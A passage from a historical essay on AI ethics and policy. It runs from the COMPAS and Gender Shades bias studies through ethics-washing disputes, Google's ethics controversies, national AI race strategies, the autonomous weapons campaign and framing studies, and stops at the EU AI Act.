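COMPAS drew the most attention of any case. Northpointe sold this software to American courts to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, called the software "biased against blacks".

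ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores with criminal records and looked for a new arrest within two years, counting any score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black people and 23 percent of white people as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28 percent of Black people and 48 percent of white people as low risk.

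Northpointe replied that the score meant the same thing for everyone. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. Suppose a tool scores 100 people in each of two groups, and police later arrest 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

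| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people with no new arrest who got a flag | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, so the tool passes Northpointe's test. But a person who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint. The makers could remove that difference by flagging 24 more people in group B who will stay out of trouble. Only 12 of that group's 44 flags, or 27 percent, would then be right, and a judge would have reason to take a flag less seriously for B than for A.

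Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group with a new arrest, v is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of new arrests that the tool missed. If p differs between two groups and v does not, the false alarm rates and the miss rates cannot both be equal. In the Broward data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If v and m were the same for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false alarm rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the difference in new arrest rates accounts for much of the gap.

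Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Such scores can satisfy three common notions of fairness together only if the groups have equal rates of the predicted outcome or the prediction is perfect. COMPAS was far from perfect, ranking a random pair of defendants correctly about 64 percent of the time. The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

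These proofs showed that somebody has to decide which errors matter more, so they did not clear COMPAS. That decision depends on what the score is for. Unequal false alarms are unjust if a high score keeps people in jail, but may not be if it gets them help with housing or addiction. The data also record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce it.

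*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with stimulating research on algorithmic fairness. It also found that the reporters had kept too many people with new arrests in their data, which inflated the arrest rates but had little effect on the investigation's well-known error rates. Critics also objected to the secrecy of the scores. Northpointe would not share its calculations, and Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* notes that defendants could rarely find out the basis for their scores.

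### Gender Shades

In the second influential study, *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, 80 percent in one and 86 percent in another. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use.

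| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company that published only the bottom row could have called its product about 90 percent accurate. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the portraits but at least 61 percent of each product's errors. Lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and sharp, and found the same pattern.

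The study tested whether software could guess a person's sex, not whether it could recognise who the person was. People who cited it against police face recognition were therefore extrapolating, although earlier research had found that recognition systems were also less accurate for Black people and women. The harm they feared occurred in January 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera.

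Companies could respond to *Gender Shades* without changing their business. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent and IBM's to 17 percent. The improvement divided the people who had welcomed the study, because those who objected to misidentification wanted the software to work equally well on every face, while those who objected to surveillance gained nothing from software that recognised Black protesters more reliably.

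### The institutions that followed

*Gender Shades* appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, in February 2018. The conference grew out of small workshops that computer scientists had held since 2014. It gave them, and the lawyers and sociologists who joined them, a place to publish. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. In a report that year, the institute urged courts, schools and welfare agencies to stop using systems whose workings outsiders could not examine.

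Civil rights groups brought lawyers, members and lobbying experience to the debate. In July 2018 more than 100 of them signed a statement opposing risk scores in pretrial detention decisions. The same month, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80 percent, whereas Amazon advised police to use 95. The objection was fair, but it also meant the result depended on a setting police officers might never change.

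Meanwhile, organisations were publishing ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had produced its own. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, privacy in 47, and solidarity in 6.

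These numbers overstate the agreement, because the documents differed on what the words meant and what anyone should do about them. On transparency, for instance, data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. The count also includes the Future of Life Institute's principles, OpenAI's charter and a report on the malicious use of AI, which belong largely under the safety and security framings, so it doesn't measure support for the ethics framing alone. "Ethics" was easy to adopt because it had become the common label for any concern about AI.

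### The charge of ethics washing

By 2018 critics had begun to suspect that the label was useful to companies for that reason. "Ethics washing" means promoting ethics for show, to head off criticism or regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics the new "industry self-regulation". Wagner described a conference where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the company's receipt of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner criticized governments too, asking why the European Commission was preparing ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of simply enforcing the charter.

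In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of paying for academic debate to stall regulation. Because this is a claim about the companies' motives, it needs evidence from inside them.

Rodrigo Ochigame wrote *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) for The Intercept after 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame distinguished three possibilities for a technology such as face recognition: no legal regulation, rules that require technical adjustments without much cost to profits, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies supported voluntary principles or mild rules and opposed restriction, and talk of "fair" algorithms suited that position. Ochigame noted that Microsoft lobbied in Washington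 state for a law requiring tests for bias while cities elsewhere were passing bans.

The best-documented episode concerned bail. In 2018 California passed a law replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, and the Partnership on AI drafted advice to the state's courts. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded the Partnership in 2016, and non-profit groups and universities had joined it. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of the scores. They complained that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito stayed, but wrote privately to a financier that "they water down stuff we try to say". In the final text, the Partnership acknowledged that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without a hearing.

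This is good evidence that a body founded by companies softened a demand for a ban. It is weaker evidence of a plan to protect profits because, as Ochigame conceded, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold bail software. Ochigame's larger claim, that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field, is hard to reconcile with the field's best-known findings. Reporters produced the COMPAS investigation, and *Gender Shades*, which embarrassed Microsoft, came from Microsoft itself and Ito's own Media Lab.

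*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked for influence in funding, and compared large technology companies with the tobacco companies that once paid for research on lung cancer. It examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had received money from a large technology company, compared with 52 percent of all the computer science professors with known funding. Including past jobs and student grants raises the figure for the ethics group to 32 of 33.

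Those figures show dependence, but they don't show that companies singled out ethics. In Abdalla and Abdalla's own tables, the share for professors who work on AI of any kind is also 58 percent (48 of 83). Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little about their funding to be counted, and a single paper was enough to put someone in the ethics group. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents, but no comparable archive existed for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money influences the choice of questions whether or not anyone means it to. They found that Google had sponsored the fairness conference in each of its first three years, and that all but one of the ethics workshops at the largest machine learning conference from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser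 with ties to a large technology company.

Others worried that the accusation was also doing harm. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that companies were using the word "ethics" to resist regulation, but objected that critics had started to treat moral philosophy as a public relations exercise. People need moral reasoning to decide whether a ban is better than an audit. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, added that criticism of AI can also hide people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. Neither Bietti nor Harcourt defends the companies. Wagner also wanted better ethics and proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethical scheme seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the scheme conflicts with the law.

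### Two cases at Google

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, including questions about face recognition and fairness. Thousands of employees demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. *How can we know if you are serious* (2025) recounts that Google dissolved the council after nine days.

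Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to seek outside opinions in other ways. James wrote in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility. Wagner told the Press Herald that "creating an ethics board" was not enough without some means of holding the company to account. The council had no power to stop a product, which supports Wagner's point. But it collapsed over its membership before doing any work, so nobody can know whether Google would have followed its advice.

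The second case concerned Gebru, who had moved to Google and co-led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 she and her co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the kind of system that later powered chatbots. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudice they absorb from training text, and fluent output that readers mistake for understanding. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

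Google and Gebru disagree about what followed. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told who had criticised the paper, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said that she had not resigned but had offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused her conditions, and that the company dismissed her at once, citing an email in which she criticised its treatment of women and minorities. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but did not say that Google had dismissed her.

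Reviewers for the fairness conference later accepted the paper, so outside specialists thought it good enough to publish. Leaked documents cited by Abdalla and Abdalla also showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff before writing on certain topics. Neither fact settles whether Gebru resigned, and Dean's complaint about the deadline could still be accurate. But they make it hard to believe that quality was Google's only concern. A company that wanted ethics purely for show would probably not have hired Gebru, whose best-known study had criticised her previous employer's product. Her case suggests the narrower conclusion that a company may pay for sincere criticism and still control its publication.

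### What campaigners asked for and what they got

| Remedy | Main supporters | Adopted by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles and software for detecting bias | Technology companies | Widely |
| Compulsory audits or impact assessments | Data protection offices, non-profit groups, researchers | Rarely; Canada required assessments of its federal agencies' automated decisions |
| A right to challenge a decision | Civil rights lawyers, privacy groups | In the EU, for important decisions made wholly by machine |
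| An end to risk scores in bail decisions | Civil rights groups, opponents of jail expansion | In few places; California's law never took effect |
| Bans on face recognition by public bodies | The ACLU and local groups | In more than a dozen American cities |

Principles spread fastest because an organisation could adopt them without anyone else's consent, and others could seldom show that it had broken them. The tools that came with them did some good, as the improvement after *Gender Shades* suggests, but companies still decided whether to sell their products and to whom.

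Efforts to establish rights of appeal had little success in American courts. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison with a COMPAS score in the file, and Loomis argued that he could not contest a secret formula. The state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016. It let judges keep using the score if they received written warnings about its limits and did not rely on it alone. In California, voters rejected the bail law in a referendum in November 2020. Civil rights groups had campaigned against the law, but the bail bond industry had also spent millions of dollars opposing it to protect its business, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of algorithms.

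The bans on face recognition were the campaigners' clearest success. San Francisco passed the first in May 2019. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed that year, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020. A ban of this kind had an identifiable target, unlike a law against uncontrollable superintelligence, and a city council could tell its own police to stop. Evidence of bias, which sponsors cited, was only part of the reason the bans passed. The ACLU had been promoting local control over police surveillance since 2016, before *Gender Shades* was published, and the San Francisco ordinance also cited the danger of constant government monitoring, an objection that would apply even to software that made no errors.

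Companies also acted after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 led to large protests against racism in policing. IBM withdrew its general-purpose face recognition products, Amazon suspended police use of its service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it. These decisions were voluntary, but they went beyond the technical adjustments companies had preferred until then.

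Most of the city bans covered only the city's own departments. Federal agents, shops and landlords could still use face recognition, although Portland also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. A council could also loosen its ban. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022.

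## National strategies present AI as a race, 2016 to 2021

While city councils were banning face recognition, national governments were writing their first AI strategies. Canada published one in March 2017, and many countries with large economies did the same over the next two years. In these strategies, governments promised to respect privacy and fairness, but they also warned, often more urgently, about falling behind other countries.

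### China's plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the strategy that caused the most alarm abroad, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In its opening lines, the council said it wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The plan's targets, as summarised in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), were to keep pace with the world's most advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world in most respects by 2030.

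In March 2016 a Google DeepMind program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at go. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the match had helped persuade it, and compared the effect to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. But officials presented the plan mainly as economic policy. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a vice minister of science called it a major step in the country's strategy of growth through innovation. DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists the plan's basic principles, which include concentrating state resources on large projects and letting the market lead in commercial uses, with ethical regulation among the government's tasks. Chinese technology companies had already invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018)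 point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), twelve days after the plan appeared. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. These were the dates in the State Council's plan, but Schmidt presented its targets as a forecast.

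Whether "race" was the right word depends on what the countries were supposed to be racing for. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the harsher view that the race for global dominance began as a fiction promoted almost only in the West. That view is hard to reconcile with the State Council's remark about a first-mover advantage, but it fits the race to build superintelligence better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious sign, at least in public, that China is trying to build superintelligence before the United States, but adds that China may feel compelled to try if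 Americans keep talking of a race.

### The American commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defence act of August 2018. The commission's task, as quoted in its *Final Report*, was to advance AI so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Congress had therefore defined the problem before the members met, though the act also told them to consider ethical concerns and the risks of military use.

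NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists 15 members. Schmidt was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice chair. Andrew Jassy came from Amazon, Safra Catz from Oracle, Eric Horvitz from Microsoft and Andrew Moore from Google. Others had backgrounds in universities, government and the intelligence agencies' venture fund, but no member represented a civil rights organisation. Another member, Jason Matheny, had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and in 2019 founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Someone with a background in the safety framing thus helped write the country's main statement of the competition framing.

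The four companies stood to gain from military demand for AI. All of them sold cloud computing, and in December 2022 the Pentagon gave each a share of a contract worth up to $9 billion. But any panel that wanted people who ran large AI systems would have turned to such companies, so this doesn't show that their executives shaped the recommendations to suit sales. In its report the commission stressed its openness, citing five public meetings and the release of more than 2,500 pages under freedom of information law. It didn't mention that a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, first had to win two court rulings that the commission was subject to open records and open meetings laws.

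NSCAI was a skilful policy entrepreneur. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commission said it would not wait for its final report to share its ideas, partly because Congress was about to decide the year's budget and defence legislation. It also drafted bills and executive orders for others to use.

The final report followed on 1 March 2021. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* describes its two pillars as defending America and winning the technology competition, and Inside Defense noted that the commission framed most of its findings around competition with China. The commission wanted to raise federal spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, set up an academy to train technologists for government, and keep American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's, partly by restricting exports of manufacturing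 equipment. VentureBeat reported Schmidt's summary: "to win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership".

In this argument, protecting privacy and civil liberties was also a way to compete. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) reports the commission's view that the public would trust intelligence and police agencies with AI only if those agencies respected civil rights. Schmidt told Congress that the United States had to offer a democratic alternative to "digital authoritarianism".

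Much of this became law. A former spokesperson told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*) that Congress had put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) sets out that act's AI provisions. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* records that the next year's act required reports and briefings on what the Defense Department was doing about the rest of the recommendations. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry, and the government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Civilian AI research fared worse, with federal spending still at a few billion dollars a year.

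The adoption of so many of its proposals is better evidence of influence than most groups can show. But the count comes from the commission's own side, and Congress had written the commission's mandate and chosen most of its members. Several of the measures had their own sponsors, and a worldwide chip shortage would have drawn attention to the industry anyway. The commission gave lawmakers wording and a timetable, but it is much less clear that it changed what they wanted.

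### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The commission also recommended developing fully autonomous weapons, for use only when commanders authorised them in accordance with international law. This rejected an older definition of the military danger. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. The campaigners located the danger in the weapon itself, whoever owned it. They argued that such a machine could not judge a situation well enough to obey the laws of war, that nobody would be answerable for its mistakes, and that letting it decide whom to kill offended human dignity. Under the competition framing, the danger was that the other side would get the weapon first, and the remedy was to build it sooner.

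Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. They met under a United Nations convention whose members decide by consensus, so any country developing such weapons could block a treaty. In 2019 the members agreed on 11 non-binding principles, and in December 2021 a review conference ended without a decision to negotiate a ban.

The press had lost interest earlier. In *Contending Frames*, a CSET study, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They used keyword lists to look for four frames in the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI.

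| Frame | What the article describes | Articles, 2012 to 2020 | Articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race or rivalry between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 |
| World Without Work | Machines that replace human labour | 688 | 301 |
| Economic Gold Rush | Great wealth from higher productivity | 670 | 337 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose targets without supervision | 480 | 96 |

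In 2015, when the campaign was especially active, Killer Robots was almost as common as Competition. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Its share fell, but the number of articles may have held steady, because nearly half of all the articles that mentioned AI dated from 2020 alone. Some of the articles behind the 2015 peak were also probably about superintelligence instead. The keywords for Killer Robots included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", and these articles mentioned Elon Musk, who was then warning about superintelligence, more than anyone else.

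The Competition figure needs even more care. The search counted rivalry between companies as well as between countries, and about 30 percent of the hits came from three press release services. The frame also peaked as a share of articles on AI in 2015, two years before China's plan, so the plan cannot have created it. More than 95 percent of the articles contained none of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles that appeared to contain no frame and found six that the search had missed. At that rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 articles in the whole collection, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* were not in the database.

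The study is good evidence that talk of competition outlasted talk of killer robots in the press, but it provides little evidence about whether competition displaced the campaign against them. That campaign continued, and in December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons.

### Ethics in American strategy documents

In a study published in 2023, Schiff examined what American officials themselves wrote about AI. Schiff read 63 documents from the federal government's online collection of its key AI documents, about 2,300 pages from 2016 to 2020, and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs.

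| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents in which it is the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, meaning economic benefit | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Competition with other countries was therefore less prominent in these documents than in the commission's report. The most common "problem" was that America might fail to realise the benefits of AI. This concerns a missed opportunity, so it isn't one of the four framings of AI risk, but it becomes the competition framing when someone adds that another country will seize the opportunity instead.

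Nearly every document mentioned ethics, but usually in the introduction or the mission statement. Four categories made up 53 percent of the solutions agencies proposed: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and wider adoption; access to data; and a more skilled workforce. Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, the kinds of events that had led to the ethics framing, while 40 mentioned events such as a technical advance or a rival's progress. Officials also tended to value ethics as a means to other goals. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, wanted public trust partly to protect its own reputation.

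Schiff suggests several reasons. Officials could accept a technical fix for bias but not a programme to reduce inequality. The Commerce Department reported that people agreed technical standards should include ethics, but nobody was sure how. Each agency also interpreted the general promise in terms of its usual work, so the road safety agency wrote about crashes and the armed forces about whether soldiers could trust their equipment. This sometimes helped, as military and intelligence agencies produced some of the most detailed ethical principles in the collection.

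The result depends partly on how one sorts the topics. Schiff's ethical category, which covered fairness, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values, made up about 16 percent of the problems. Schiff put privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and trust in a "hybrid" category because officials often justified them on economic grounds. Counting privacy as an ethical concern regardless of the official's motive would make the ethical share larger. Schiff also did all the coding alone, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have disagreed, and the collection leaves out most of what happened in Congress.

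### Did the public lead Congress?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whose concerns lawmakers were following. The study used about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. The frames were again identified by keywords.

The method is a time-series test of whether changes in one series of numbers help predict changes in another. For example, a researcher with weekly counts of tweets by the public and by Congress first predicts each week's count for Congress from its own earlier counts, to account for habits and slow trends. The researcher then adds the public's counts for the previous two weeks. If the predictions improve by more than chance would explain, the public leads Congress. The researcher also runs the test in the opposite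 direction. If Congress's tweets do not help predict the public's, the public was probably not just copying Congress.

A lead of this kind still doesn't prove that the public influenced Congress. A committee might announce on the 1st of the month that it will hold a hearing on AI on the 20th. If enthusiasts discuss the hearing from the 2nd and members of Congress tweet about it on the 20th, the public comes first, but Congress caused both sets of tweets. Or a company might publish a report that enthusiasts notice within hours and congressional offices notice a week later. The public again comes first, but Congress would have tweeted just as much if every enthusiast had stayed silent. Adding newspaper coverage to the test, as Schiff did, accounts for some of these hidden causes but not those that nobody measured.

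Schiff found that public attention to AI led attention in Congress, and not the reverse. In a separate test, when public tweeting in a given week was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary swing, Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets than its usual 6.7. Because this test compared counts within the same week, it cannot show which came first.

| Tweets about | Rise in Congress's tweets | Could chance easily explain it? |
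|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | No |
| Innovation | 20% | No |
| Ethics | 13% | Yes |
| Competition | 4% | Yes |

Schiff concluded that lawmakers seemed to follow the public only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side. For ethics, it is safer to read the result as inconclusive. The estimate is above zero, and its difference from the estimate for innovation could be due to chance. Members of Congress tweeted about AI so rarely, fewer than three times per seat in three years, that the test could have detected only a strong effect.

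Ethics and competition both rose from almost nothing in Congress's tweets on AI, ethics to about half and competition to about a quarter. Over the same years, the share of public tweets about ethics rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. These Twitter users probably weren't what drew lawmakers to the two subjects. They also weren't typical citizens, since people who put #AI in a tweet tend to work in the industry or sell to it.

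### Three debates in Germany

Lawmakers, interest groups and newspapers can discuss the same topic but want different things done about it. A study of Germany compared all three between November 2017 and November 2019, the year before and the year after the government adopted its AI strategy. It used a random sample of 281 articles from two national newspapers, 356 contributions to parliamentary debates and 818 comments from organisations to a government consultation. The researchers extracted 1,035 statements from these and recorded the policy issue each speaker connected with AI and the policy instrument they proposed.

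In Germany, technology, business and education were prominent issues in parliament, among the organisations and in the newspapers, but the proposed remedies differed much more. Members of parliament talked mostly about investment and about information and education, which suggested that the problem was mainly a lack of money and knowledge. The organisations also favoured information and education, but alongside regulation. Newspaper coverage was split between regulation and the idea that companies and other private bodies should act by themselves, and it gave more prominence to civil rights.

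In the second year regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the newspapers, so the two debates were starting to converge. The evidence is thin because it covers only one country, two years and a single consultation. A second coder also checked the first coder's work instead of coding independently, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

### Governance as an answer to controversy

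By 2018 governments were under pressure from people who wanted more AI and from people who feared it, and many responded by promising good governance. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues examined 49 policy documents published from 2016 to 2018 by governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and campaign groups in Europe and the United States. The documents hardly ever define "governance", but they commonly argue that a few large companies control the development of AI and neglect society's needs. They conclude that the state should take a more active part and that the public should have a say.

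This story appeals to groups with opposing interests. The state promises to promote AI, which pleases companies and economics ministries, and to guarantee safety, which reassures critics. It invites those who are still dissatisfied to join a forum. For example, a civil rights group that wants to ban face recognition in public places and a manufacturer that wants to sell it to every police force could both support "inclusive governance of face recognition" without giving up anything.

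Such a promise can settle the dispute if the forum has the power to decide, the group can afford to attend, and the government has said what happens when the two sides fail to agree. Without these conditions, the promise suppresses the dispute, because the meetings continue while the manufacturer sells its product, and anyone who complains is told that a process is under way. Ulnicane and colleagues found that the documents contained little about powerful interests taking over a forum, the cost of taking part, or participants failing to reach a consensus.

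In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Industry representatives outnumbered those from civil society and academia. One member, Metzinger, a critic of company-funded ethics debates, later said he had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. By his account, industry members objected, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. The law the Commission proposed in 2021 included a ban on certain kinds of citizen scoring by public authorities, but it excluded military AI and so did not cover autonomous weapons.

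### Remedies that a race favours, and remedies it makes costly

*Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges* (Ulnicane, 2022) re-examined the same 49 documents to see what governments wanted AI for. The documents presented AI as a source of both growth and solutions to problems such as disease and climate change, and rarely discussed whether the two aims might conflict. Fear of lagging behind was common, and the European Commission wrote that "European industry cannot miss the train." Such fears are much older than AI. British governments worried in turn about German, American, Soviet and Japanese technology, and usually responded by spending more on research. Ulnicane cites the economist Paul Krugman's objection that countries do not compete as companies do, because a country can benefit from an invention made elsewhere.

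| Remedy | How it looks in a race | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | An investment in national strength | The American commission's target of $32 billion a year |
| Skills | Experts are a national resource that rivals may take | The proposed academy for government technologists |
| Data | Raw material that should flow freely to developers | A presidential order of 2019 to open federal data to AI researchers |
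| Export controls | Slowing the rival is as good as speeding up | The chip rules of 2022 |
| Precaution | Time that the rival can use to catch up | Regulation as a "burden" in many strategies |
| Limits on use | They bind only the countries that accept them | The failed treaty on autonomous weapons |

The argument against precaution depends on a seldom-stated estimate of how far behind a rival is. If a new system needs six months of safety tests, a country that runs them will keep its lead over a rival two years behind but lose it to one four months behind. Whoever supplies the estimate can therefore make testing look prudent or reckless, and in the United States the estimates often came from people who wanted larger budgets or fewer rules.

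As early as 2019, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* argued that even a race that exists only as a story makes safety measures and cooperation less likely, because people act on the story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) added that talk of an arms race restrains regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither paper shows how much regulation a country would have adopted without such talk. Ulnicane also found an important exception in the European Commission, which presented strict rules as a competitive advantage that would give customers a reason to prefer European AI. Supporters of regulation can therefore still make their case when AI is defined as a race, but they have to show that a rule helps their country win.

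The competition framing also affected which rights violations governments acted on. In October 2019 the United States put several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, saying their products had helped repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. One was Megvii, the maker of the Face++ software that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. The complaint about surveillance came from the ethics framing, but the trade restriction also suited the competition framing because it applied to Chinese companies, while American police departments could still buy face recognition from American ones.

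## Legislatures turn broad concerns into specific rules, 2018 to 2026

The European Commission, which saw strict rules as a competitive advantage, spent five years getting them passed. It began with 52 experts it had appointed in 2018. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, listed seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The experts described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but left the legal part to others.

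A law, unlike such guidelines, has to specify who must do what, by when, and the penalty for not complying. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024.

### Fundamental rights in a product safety law

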